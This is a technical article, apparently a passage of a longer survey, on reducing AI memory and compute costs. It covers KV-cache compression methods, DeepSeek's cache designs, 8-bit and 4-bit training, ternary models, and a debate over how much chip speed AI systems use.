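The same cap applies to memory in training. In the simplest way to train on many chips, each chip processes different text but holds a full copy of the parameters, the latest adjustments to them, and the running averages that the training method uses. A common recipe needs 16 bytes per parameter for all of this, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1,120 GB on every chip. Sharding methods such as ZeRO, which DeepSeek adapted to train the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), store one slice of these numbers on each chip and let it fetch the other slices over the network when it needs them. With 64 chips, each holds 17.5 GB, a 64-fold saving. Sharding cannot save more than this because the cluster now holds each number only once. It also doesn't reduce the memory used by the intermediate results that each chip computes from its own text, since those are not duplicates.

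### Sharing heads and compressing them into one vector

Once the gaps and duplicates are gone, engineers can save more memory only by storing less for each token. One option is grouped-query attention, which reduces the number of KV heads by having several query heads share the same keys and values, instead of giving each its own as in the original design of attention. If the 80-layer model has 64 query heads, each of its 8 KV heads serves eight of them. Without sharing, its cache for 131,072 tokens would take 320 GiB instead of 40 GiB.

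Developers can convert an existing model to share keys and values between heads without retraining it from scratch. *GQA* (2023) describes how to do this for multi-query attention, the extreme case in which all the query heads use a single set of keys and values. The developer averages the matrices that produce the different heads' keys and values, then trains the model for a small fraction of its original training steps so it can adapt. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting with random ones.

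The number of KV heads can't fall below one, so the 80-layer model could save at most another factor of eight this way. Quality is likely to suffer before that point. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) reports that both grouped-query and multi-query attention make models perform worse, because they remove parameters.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves more memory with less loss of quality. For each token, the model multiplies its internal list of numbers by a learned matrix to get one much shorter list, the latent vector. Other learned matrices turn this vector back into separate keys and values for every head. The cache needs to hold only the latent vector and a small extra key that encodes the token's position.

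In *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), storage per token in each layer falls from 2 × heads × head width to the length of the latent vector, excluding the position key. With 64 heads of width 128, separate keys and values take 16,384 numbers per token, and eight shared key-value heads reduce that to 2,048. A latent vector of 512 numbers would take a quarter of that, and each head would still have its own keys and values.

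The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes latent attention as comparable in quality to the original design. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 KB of cache per token, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. The three models also have different numbers of layers, so latent attention may not account for the whole difference.

A shorter latent vector holds less information about each token. No formula gives the minimum workable length, so developers have to find it by training models and testing them.

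### Fewer bits per number

Engineers can also store each number in the cache with fewer bits. Lossless compression, which leaves the numbers unchanged, gives only a small gain. *KVSeal* (Liang and Mi, November 2026) shortens the code for the part of each number that records its magnitude, which is possible because most numbers in a cache are of similar magnitude. This shrinks the cache by a factor of about 1.3 and makes a model write up to 1.19 times as fast.

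Larger savings require rounding the stored numbers, but a few numbers in a key or value may be much larger than the others. The rounding levels then have to be far apart to cover the whole range, which makes the small numbers very inexact.

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed largely at Google, that begins by rotating each vector at random. A rotation might turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, −4, 4), which has the same length but no outlier. After a random rotation, each number in a long vector follows nearly the same bell curve, whatever the original vector was, so one set of rounding levels, worked out in advance, suits every vector. To read the vector back, the program reverses the rotation.

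Zandieh and colleagues also proved how close this comes to the best possible method. They measure error as the average squared distance between the original vector and the rounded one, for a vector of length 1. With b bits per number, the error is

- at least 1/4^b for any method, on some vector
- at most 2.7/4^b for TurboQuant, on every vector

The lower bound comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. With b bits for each of d numbers, there are only 2^(b×d) possible codes, so the program can reproduce only that many vectors exactly. It has to round every other vector to one of them. If the original vector could point in any direction, the average distance to the nearest reproducible vector can't be smaller than this bound.

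An extra bit per number cuts the smallest possible error by a factor of four, so the factor of 2.7 equals about 0.7 bits per number. A perfect method would need at least 2.8 bits per number to match TurboQuant at 3.5 bits, a saving of about a fifth. Zandieh and colleagues considered giving common codes fewer bits than rare ones, but this would have saved only 5%, and they left it out to keep the method simple and fast.

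This bound limits progress less strictly than a chip's peak speed does, because it applies to the worst possible vector and to methods that compress each vector separately. Real keys and values have patterns that a method can use to do better, as latent attention does when it replaces the keys and values of many heads with one short vector. The bound also concerns errors in the stored numbers, and nobody has proved how much of this error a model can tolerate before its answers get worse.

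Attention uses keys only through their dot products with queries, and the rounding that minimises squared distance also shrinks these products. At one bit per number, they average 64% of their true value. Zandieh and colleagues therefore offer a second version of TurboQuant, which uses one of its bits to correct this bias.

The second version is much further from its limit. At four bits, its error in dot products is about 12 times the lower bound, a gap equivalent to 1.8 bits. Critics of *TurboQuant* have found ways to close some of that gap. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) reports that an older method, EDEN, is more accurate with two bits than TurboQuant's second version is with three. *OScaR* (2026) tests another method against TurboQuant, but omits TurboQuant's correction step because it made the models perform worse.

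### How rounding affects long texts

Zandieh and colleagues found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits. They tested TurboQuant on models with seven or eight billion parameters, partly by hiding a sentence in a text of up to 104,000 tokens and asking the model to find it. In *TurboQuant*, a Google blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) reported no loss of accuracy at 3 bits. They also reported computing attention scores up to eight times faster at 4 bits than with 32-bit keys, but models usually store 16-bit keys.

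Finding one odd sentence is a fairly easy task. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, tried harder ones on four models, with between 30 billion and over 200 billion parameters. One test requires a model to retrieve particular items from a long conversation. These are the average scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens:

| Cache format | Score |
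|---|---|
| 16-bit | 45.8% |
| Ordinary 8-bit | 43.1% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 43.0% |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | 42.3% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and 4-bit values | 33.5% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | 31.2% |

The first three scores differ by no more than the test's random variation, and the 4-bit score is only slightly lower. Most of the loss comes from cutting the keys from four bits to three, and it occurs mainly in texts of 128,000 tokens or more. On mathematics and programming problems that require long reasoning, the formats with 3-bit keys lowered another Qwen3 model's score by about 20 points and the largest model's by up to about 8.

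TurboQuant also made the models slower. The chip has to convert the stored numbers back to 16 bits before it can compute attention, and total output fell to between 66% and 80% of the 16-bit rate. Ordinary 8-bit storage avoids the conversion because the chip can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers directly. It doubled the cache's capacity without reducing speed, so Kurtić and colleagues recommend it as the default.

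Smaller cache formats still help when memory runs out. In a test of Llama-3.3-70B on four H100s, a burst of requests filled the 16-bit cache, and the longest waits for a first token reached about 17 seconds. With TurboQuant, they were under 3.5 seconds, and with 8-bit storage, about 1.3 seconds. TurboQuant's 4-bit format holds up to 3.4 times as much text as the 16-bit format in the same memory.

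Even 8-bit storage can fail on long texts if the chip adds up long sums with too little precision. The vLLM project reports that accuracy on a hidden-sentence test dropped from 91% to 13% when the chip both stored the cache and computed attention in 8 bits. Accuracy rose back to 89% once the developers moved the partial sums into 32-bit numbers, though this slowed prompt processing.

*RateQuant* (2026) gives more bits to the parts of the cache where errors do the most harm, which recovers about three quarters of the quality lost at an average of 4 bits. At 2.5 bits, rounding errors limit quality even with the best allocation. For existing models, then, most of the safe memory saving comes from going from 16 bits to 4. Going from 4 to 3 would shrink the remaining cache by only a quarter.

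### Keeping or reading fewer tokens

A model rarely needs every earlier token to write the next one. Software can drop the less important tokens from the cache, which saves memory, or keep them all and read only a few each time, which saves time but leaves the cache as large as before.

Dropping tokens is risky because the program has to choose which ones to drop before the user asks the next question. Zandieh and colleagues compared several methods that shrank the cache to a quarter of its size. SnapKV and PyramidKV, which drop tokens, were worse at finding the hidden sentence than TurboQuant, which keeps every token at lower precision. Liang and Mi warn that dropping tokens or rounding heavily can make accuracy collapse on long prompts even when it holds on short ones.

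Merging tokens is a gentler option. GraceKV, a method from August 2026, arranges cache entries in trees, where a higher entry can represent all those below it. It then divides a fixed memory budget across the whole model, keeping single tokens where detail matters and merged entries elsewhere. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) reports that GraceKV ranked first in 25 of 32 test settings and remained robust when the cache was 128 times smaller. A method could achieve both results and still lose some quality, since the ranking only compares it with other methods.

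A 128-fold saving from merging and a fourfold saving from rounding may not combine into a 512-fold saving without hurting accuracy. Wu (2026), in *MosaicKV*, found that simply combining two kinds of compression, one that reduces the number of tokens and one that shortens each token's entry, causes a significant loss of accuracy. Both methods rely on redundancy in the cache, and the first may remove redundancy that the second needs.

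Developers can avoid some of this loss by training the model with a compressed cache from the start. DeepSeek did so for its V4 models in 2026. Some layers use compressed sparse attention, which works in three steps:

1. The model merges the entries of each group of neighbouring tokens into one, using weights it has learned.
2. A small component, the indexer, scores every merged entry for its relevance to the current query.
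3. Attention reads only the entries with the highest scores.

Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all of these entries. Every layer can also read the most recent tokens unmerged, since these usually matter most.

At one million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with the settings from the 80-layer example (8 KV heads, a head width of 128 and 16-bit numbers). The larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek-V3.2, its 2025 predecessor. V3.2 already read only selected tokens, so the memory reduction comes mainly from merging tokens.

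### A cache of 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek reduced the cache further in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model of that name needs 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash. The figure follows from the model's design. Each cache entry has two parts:

- a latent vector of 512 numbers at 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which comes to 288 bytes
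- a key of 128 numbers for the indexer, also at 4 bits, which takes up 68 bytes with its scales

That makes 356 bytes. The model has 40 layers, of which 38 use attention over the whole text, but only four of those store entries of their own. The other 34 reuse the entries of an earlier layer. Three of the four also merge each pair of tokens into one entry, which halves their cost per token:

3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890

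If all 38 layers stored their own unmerged entries in 16-bit numbers, the cache would need 48,640 bytes per token. Three changes account for the difference:

| Change | Cache shrinks by |
|---|---|
| Only 4 of 38 layers store entries | 9.5× |
| Three of the four merge pairs of tokens | 1.6× |
| 4-bit numbers replace 16-bit ones | 3.6× |
| All three | 55× |

Here the savings do multiply, at least in memory. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 117 MB, against 43 GB for the 80-layer model. (Both V4 and V4.1 also store a fixed amount for the most recent tokens, whatever the text's length.) Reading the cache now takes little computation too. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million, a 256-fold increase, adds only a quarter to the arithmetic needed for each new token.

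The cache size per token in DeepSeek's models has fallen with no sign of levelling off so far. The first model needed about 389 KB per token, DeepSeek-V3 needed 70 KB, V4-Flash about 3.6 KB and V4.1-Flash 0.89 KB. The models differ in size, and most of the reductions came from new designs rather than from improvements to an old one. A forecast based only on shared heads, or only on rounding, would have put the plateau well above 0.89 KB.

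The effect of this compression on quality is harder to measure. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, and that the 4-bit cache causes only a marginal loss. But V4.1-Flash also has a larger main network (552 billion parameters, up from 284 billion) and trained on more data (45 trillion tokens, up from 32 trillion). Both changes should raise its scores, which could hide a loss from the smaller cache. Measuring that loss directly would require comparing two models that differ only in how their caches are compressed.

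In principle, stored context could still shrink a great deal. A program could store only the text and recompute every key and value for each new token. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, or about 2 bytes, roughly 1/400 of what V4.1-Flash uses. The extra computing would make this too slow to be practical for long texts, but milder versions work. When a user returns to an old conversation, DeepSeek's servers can rebuild the detailed entries for the latest tokens by processing the last 128 tokens again. The rebuilt entries are only approximate, but DeepSeek found that this barely affected the answers. Together with the smaller cache, this method cut the data the servers keep on disk or in ordinary memory to about an eighth.

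Further compression saves less memory than it used to for texts of ordinary length. The caches of the 280 users with 8,192 tokens each took up 700 GiB in the 80-layer model, but would take up only 2 GB with V4.1-Flash. Halving that would save 1 GB on servers that hold hundreds of gigabytes of parameters. If each of those users had a million tokens of context, their caches would still take up about 250 GB, so the remaining gains are mostly in very long tasks.

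## Using fewer bits per number

Rounding the KV cache saves memory. Chips also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, so developers shorten the parameters and the results computed from them too, both to run models and to train them. Starting from 16 bits, they can halve the length of a number four times, to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Going below an average of one bit per parameter amounts to having fewer parameters.

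### Sign, exponent and fraction

Computers store decimal numbers in a kind of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits hold a power of two, and the fraction bits hold the digits after a leading 1. The number 6.5 equals 1.625 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its fraction is 0.625. More exponent bits let a format cover a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits place its values closer together.

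| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Worst rounding error | B200 peak, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 0.4% | 2,250 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 6% | 4,500 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 20% | 9,000 |

(The errors are for numbers well inside each format's range. Very small numbers can round to zero.)

Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip, and the same wires deliver more numbers at a time. On the B200, each halving of the bits per number doubles the peak arithmetic rate and halves the bytes to fetch. This halves both terms of the speed-of-light bound, so a perfectly written program would take half as long.

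### From 32 bits to 8

Engineers once trained neural networks mostly with 32-bit numbers, which have 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. On an A100, 16-bit matrix multiplication is 16 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though most of that gain comes from the special matrix units.

The older 16-bit format, FP16, cannot hold a number above 65,504, and many of the gradients used to adjust a model's parameters during training are too small for it. BF16 has the same range as 32-bit numbers but fewer fraction bits, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for language models. Developers still keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small changes add up. Just above 1, BF16 values are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again, however often the program repeats it.

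With 8 bits, the trade-off between range and precision is sharper. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) reports a test in which the E4M3 format rounded about 97% of a set of gradients to zero. E5M2, which moves one bit from the fraction to the exponent, rounded about 14% to zero.

When used carefully, 8-bit numbers reduce accuracy only slightly. In *FLAMIA*, Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 8-bit numbers in its attention. Its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 0.2% higher than with 16-bit attention.

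### Rounding a block to four bits

The 4-bit format has only 15 distinct values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. It can cover larger and smaller numbers because each block of numbers shares a scale, and the chip multiplies each stored value by that scale. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, and the whole table shares a second, 32-bit scale. With the scales included, each number takes about 4.5 bits.

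Suppose a block includes the four numbers below and 4.5 is its largest. The program picks the scale that maps 4.5 to 6, which is 0.75, then divides, rounds and multiplies back:

| Original | Divided by 0.75 | Nearest 4-bit value | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| −1.6 | −2.13 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

MXFP4, a rival format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. It would have to use a scale of 1 here to avoid cutting off the top of the range, and 4.5 would be rounded to 4.

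Outliers do the most damage. If another number in the block were 45, the scale would be 7.5, and −1.6, 0.9 and 0.15 would all round to zero. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from Nvidia, uses a random rotation to spread outliers over their neighbours, much as TurboQuant does for the cache. It also rounds gradients up or down at random. Ordinary rounding always turns 1.2 into 1, and such errors can build up over many steps. Random rounding gives 1 with 60% probability and 1.5 with 40%, so the average is 1.2.

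The recipe also uses one scale for each 16-by-16 square of parameters, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values. It keeps about 15% of the layers, mostly near the end of the network, at higher precision. Training got worse when Nvidia's researchers removed any one of the four techniques.

### The scaling laws of 2024

Before these runs, the best available evidence suggested stopping at about 8 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits. They built on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

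loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Kumar and colleagues refitted the constants and replaced N with an effective number of parameters, which shrinks as the number of bits, P, falls:

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. They took the cost of training to be proportional to N × D × P. Fewer bits make each operation cheaper, but the model then needs more parameters to reach the same loss. Their fit put the cheapest precision at 7 to 8 bits. Setting γ to 3.94, which puts the minimum at 7.5, gives these figures for a fixed loss and a fixed amount of data:

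| Bits | Parameters needed | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.9 |

Under this law, using 8 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the cost by 28%, but using 4 loses most of that saving.

But γ depends on how the program rounds, and researchers soon found better ways to round. *QuEST* (2025) moved the best trade-off to around 4 bits and trained stably even with 1-bit parameters and 1-bit intermediate results. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) put the optimum between 4 and 8 bits. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, finds that low precision need not set a minimum error, and that where rounding happens changes how fast error falls as computing grows. The 2024 optimum was therefore specific to one way of rounding, and it was measured on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters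 and 26 billion tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also studied models whose numbers developers round only after training. The more data such a model has trained on, the more rounding degrades it, and beyond some point extra training data makes the rounded model worse. Training in low precision from the start reduces this degradation.

### Training runs at four bits

In its 2025 paper, Nvidia reported a 4-bit training run of 10 trillion tokens, which it called the longest public one to date. In June 2026 the company doubled that with *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion of them for each token. Smaller studies have compared recipes more closely, including *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026).

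| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the high-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
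| Hu | 8 billion | up to 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.11% |

The baseline is 16-bit training except in Nvidia's 2025 run, where it is 8-bit.

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less direct than the others because nobody trained a version in 16 bits from the start. Instead, the developers switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens. Two of the gaps between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions ended at about 0.33%. The third shrank to 0.03%, but only while training was going wrong in both precisions, so it is poor evidence that the gap disappears.

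*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for models with up to 124 billion parameters, the fitted gap narrows as computing grows but does not close. Short tests can also mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens, and that their 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens if every layer used 4 bits.

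Training a model in 4 bits instead of 8 barely changes most test scores. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, when trained in 4 bits and 62.62% when trained in 8. Its coding average was lower in 4 bits, at 56.7% against 59.5%, though the researchers suspect this gap is partly noise. Finished models can also be converted to 4 bits with little loss. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the released 4-bit version matched the 16-bit version at 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line.

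### What the extra speed is worth

Four-bit multiplication is nominally four times as fast as 16-bit on the B200's generation of chips. Hu measured whole training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on identical hardware:

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed against 16-bit | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18,800 | 1 | none |
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
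| The same, last four blocks at 16 bits | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| Hu's MXFP4 kernels | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

Much of the missing speed is lost preparing the numbers. The chip has to find each block's scale, round the numbers, pack them and arrange them in a second layout for the backward pass. If separate kernels do these steps, they repeatedly send 16-bit data to main memory and back. NVFP4 adds another delay because the chip needs the largest number in the whole table before it can finish any block. Hu's kernels merge these steps, and the fastest reached 37,900 tokens per second.

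The MXFP4 run used about 22% of a 4-bit peak four times as high as the chip's 16-bit peak. It looks close to a ceiling only when measured against the 16-bit peak, of which it used 86%.

Speed per token also overstates the benefit, because the 16-bit run reaches the 4-bit run's final loss before using all its tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 16-bit run with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens would get within 2.11% of its final loss after about 60% of its tokens. The MXFP4 run, at 1.98 times the speed, would therefore reach that loss only about 1.2 times as fast. The equivalent speedups for the two runs with Nvidia's software are about 1.06 and 1.16 times. These figures are rough because the formula's constants came from other data.

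A small gap in loss can also offset a lot of training in a long run, because loss falls very slowly late in training. By the same formula, a 0.4% gap at 20 trillion tokens offsets the benefit of roughly a quarter of the tokens. Developers can close part of the gap by switching to 16 bits for the last stage of training, as Nvidia suggests.

### Four-bit attention

Attention gains less from using fewer bits than other layers do, because softmax sits between its two matrix multiplications. In *MpFA*, Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) timed several combinations of bit widths on a Blackwell chip with texts of about 64,000 tokens. Based on the multiplications alone, using 4 bits for both should have made attention 4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, but it ran at 0.87 times the 16-bit speed. Using 4 bits for the first and 8 for the second should have made it 2.67 times as fast, but made it 1.38 times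 as fast.

The cycle counts explain the second result. For each block, 16-bit attention took 1,707 cycles, including 1,024 for the multiplications. The mixed version cut the multiplications to 384 cycles, but the total fell only to 1,235. Even if the multiplications had taken no time, the other 683 cycles would have limited the speedup to 2.5 times. The all-4-bit version was slower than the mixed version because softmax produces its weights in the middle of the kernel, so the chip has to find scales for them, round them and move them to another part of its memory before it can continue.

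Hu's September 2026 attention kernel avoids part of this work by turning scores directly into 4-bit codes, without first computing accurate exponentials. It reached 2,998 trillion FLOP/s on a GB200, about twice the speed of 16-bit attention but only around a third of the chip's 4-bit peak. The shortcut introduced a typical error of 34% in the output on random test data, though an image-recognition model using the kernel scored as well as before on one test.

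The B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, but the kernel's best speed on it was only 5% higher, at 3,159 trillion FLOP/s. On texts of 32,768 tokens, the kernel was slightly slower than on the GB200. Hu attributes this to the on-chip memory for intermediate results, which still holds only four blocks, so the next multiplication often has no room for its results. On the GB200, removing nearly all the softmax work, which makes the answers wrong, shortened the time by only 5%.

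In training, the gains are smaller still. Low-precision attention made a complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model 1.09 to 1.14 times as fast. Every longer run that used MXFP4 for the softmax weights and values diverged (its loss began to climb), so Hu kept both at 8 bits.

FLAMIA, a set of training kernels published in November 2026, reached a similar compromise. On a B200, its 8-bit version ran attention 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best existing kernel for each workload. Velikonivtsev and colleagues also built an all-4-bit version, but it was slower because attention in training uses each matrix in two orientations, and the 4-bit instructions need a separately rounded copy for each. Making the copies took about half of the backward pass's time. A mixed 4-bit and 8-bit version had the fastest backward kernel, but it raised the loss by 0.6% in the 100-billion-token run.

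They also found that low precision can look better than it is. If several tokens share a scale, a large value in a later token changes how the chip rounds the earlier ones, which leaks information about text the model should not have seen. Small models trained with this leak had losses of 0.811 to 0.827 when tested with their own kernel, apparently better than a 16-bit model's 0.852. When they were tested with exact attention, their losses rose to between 0.888 and 0.940.

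### Ternary and one-bit models

After 4 bits, the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then to 1. Most work on these last two halvings concerns ternary models, in which every parameter is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. If the three values are equally common, each parameter carries log2(3), or about 1.58 bits.

Ternary parameters mainly save memory. The shortest format Nvidia lists for Blackwell's matrix units is 4 bits, and software usually expands ternary parameters to 8 or 16 bits before multiplying. Saving memory helps a model writing for one user, where reading the parameters takes most of the time, but it does not reduce the computation needed for training. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison, ParetoQ, which found it best to use about 90% of the training budget at full precision before switching to low-bit training. Models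 with 2 bits or fewer per parameter also needed more tokens. QuEST's 1-bit training was stable, but 4 bits made better use of computing.

The best-known ternary model, BitNet, has 2 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. Developers now also convert already trained models to ternary form. *CAT-Q* (2026) converted models with up to 235 billion parameters within 60 hours on eight A100 GPUs, using 512 sample texts. It reports results competitive with BitNet models trained on 100,000 times as many tokens, though that ratio doesn't count the tokens used to train the original models.

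Conversion can still destroy abilities. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) used CAT-Q on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ternary model scored 0% on Math-500, a set of competition problems, when the samples were ordinary web text, and 76.8% when they came from the model's own reasoning. Much of the apparent lower limit on precision therefore came from the choice of samples.

The storage format itself can hardly be made more compact. Programs usually pack five ternary values into a byte, which in practice takes 1.625 bits per value. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, found that zeros made up 30% to 51.5% of the parameters in 29 ternary models. Their format uses one bit to mark whether a parameter is zero and, if it isn't, a second bit for its sign. The smaller files let models generate text up to 1.27 times as fast. The model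 with the most zeros needs 1.485 bits per parameter. If that model's parameters are independent and the two signs are equally common, the minimum under Shannon's theory is less than 0.1% lower.

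## How much of a chip's speed whole AI systems use

A training run or a chatbot service combines thousands of kernels on many chips, and it loses time between kernels as well as inside them. In December 2025, two specialists in making AI cheaper to run published opposite views on how much engineers could still gain.

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that store a model's parameters in fewer bits. He writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that he left that work in August 2024, partly because efficiency research was hitting diminishing returns. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, made a similar argument about hardware and concluded that artificial general intelligence is out of reach. Dan Fu, who worked on the first FlashAttention and leads kernel research at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied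 within a week that software was leaving most of the chips' speed unused.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers starts with the movement of data. Arithmetic becomes more efficient as transistors shrink, but the chip still has to bring each number to its arithmetic units, and this takes longer from further away. For example, a processor's larger caches are slower than its smallest one, although they all use the same technology. A designer could therefore put far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory could supply with data. Computer architect John Hennessy's January 2026 slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, list the energy for one access to off-chip memory as over a thousand times that of multiplying two 16-bit numbers.

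According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that manufacturers could add only once, such as matrix units, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks no such features remain, and that improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.

He also argues that each equal step of progress in AI requires multiplying the resources spent on it. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could keep taking these steps at a roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, the cost grows exponentially, so he expected only one or two more years of scaling.

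Dettmers' date for the peak looks too early. The A100 of 2020 already had matrix units, 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory, yet its successor, the H100, multiplied 16-bit numbers 3.2 times as fast. The H100 cost more, so the gain per dollar was smaller, but none of the features on his list explains the higher speed.

The next generation fits his account much better. The B200's 16-bit peak is 2.3 times the H100's, but a B200 is two large pieces of silicon joined together, and each is only about 14% faster than an H100. Measured training speeds rose by a similar amount. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-235B trained at 320 trillion FLOP/s per chip on H100s and 750 trillion on GB200s, a version of the B200 sold in racks of 72. That is 17% more per piece of silicon. In 8-bit training, the newer GB300 was only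 6% faster than the GB200 on Qwen3-235B and 18% faster on DeepSeek-V3.

This slowdown may not last. Nvidia has announced that its next generation of chips, Rubin, will do 8-bit arithmetic 3.3 times as fast. That would be a large improvement in a number format whose gains Dettmers considers exhausted.

His deadline for scaling has not fully passed, but the first year's results went against him. In November 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above its earlier trend, though better methods contributed as well as more computing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement-learning run on about 10,500 GB300s in which the model's abilities kept improving as computing increased, with no sign of a plateau in the range tested.

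### MFU in training runs

Fu argues, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, often reach an MFU of only about 20%. When finished models generate text, it is often below 10%. He expects the next tenfold gain to come from designing software and hardware together, and from innovations such as 4-bit training. He also calls current models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older chips.

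At an MFU of 20%, perfect execution would make a run five times as fast. A tenfold gain would also need a higher peak speed or less arithmetic. Four-bit training could provide only part of that gain. It made the runs Hu timed at most twice as fast, before allowing for the loss of quality.

Both of Fu's examples are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters by Nvidia's count but uses 37 billion for each token.

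Nvidia's benchmarks show how much an MFU figure depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. The speeds below are in trillions of FLOP/s per chip. The shares of peak speed assume 16-bit peaks of 989 for the H100 and 2,500 for the other two chips, and 8-bit peaks twice as high.

| Model | Chip | Format | Speed | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of peak for the format used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
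| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% | 30% |

Fu's figure of 20% is close to the 8-bit results in the last column, while Lambda's typical range of 35% to 45% is closer to the share of the 16-bit peak. The same GB200 run uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit peak or 21% of its 8-bit peak, which would imply that perfect execution would make it either 2.4 or 4.8 times as fast. The 4.8 figure is the right one for a run that does all its multiplication in 8 bits.

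These were benchmarks on at most 1,024 chips, and Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly between experts. Real runs also have breakdowns and uneven loads. Reflection AI gives an unusually full account of the main training run for its Beam model, which took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token.

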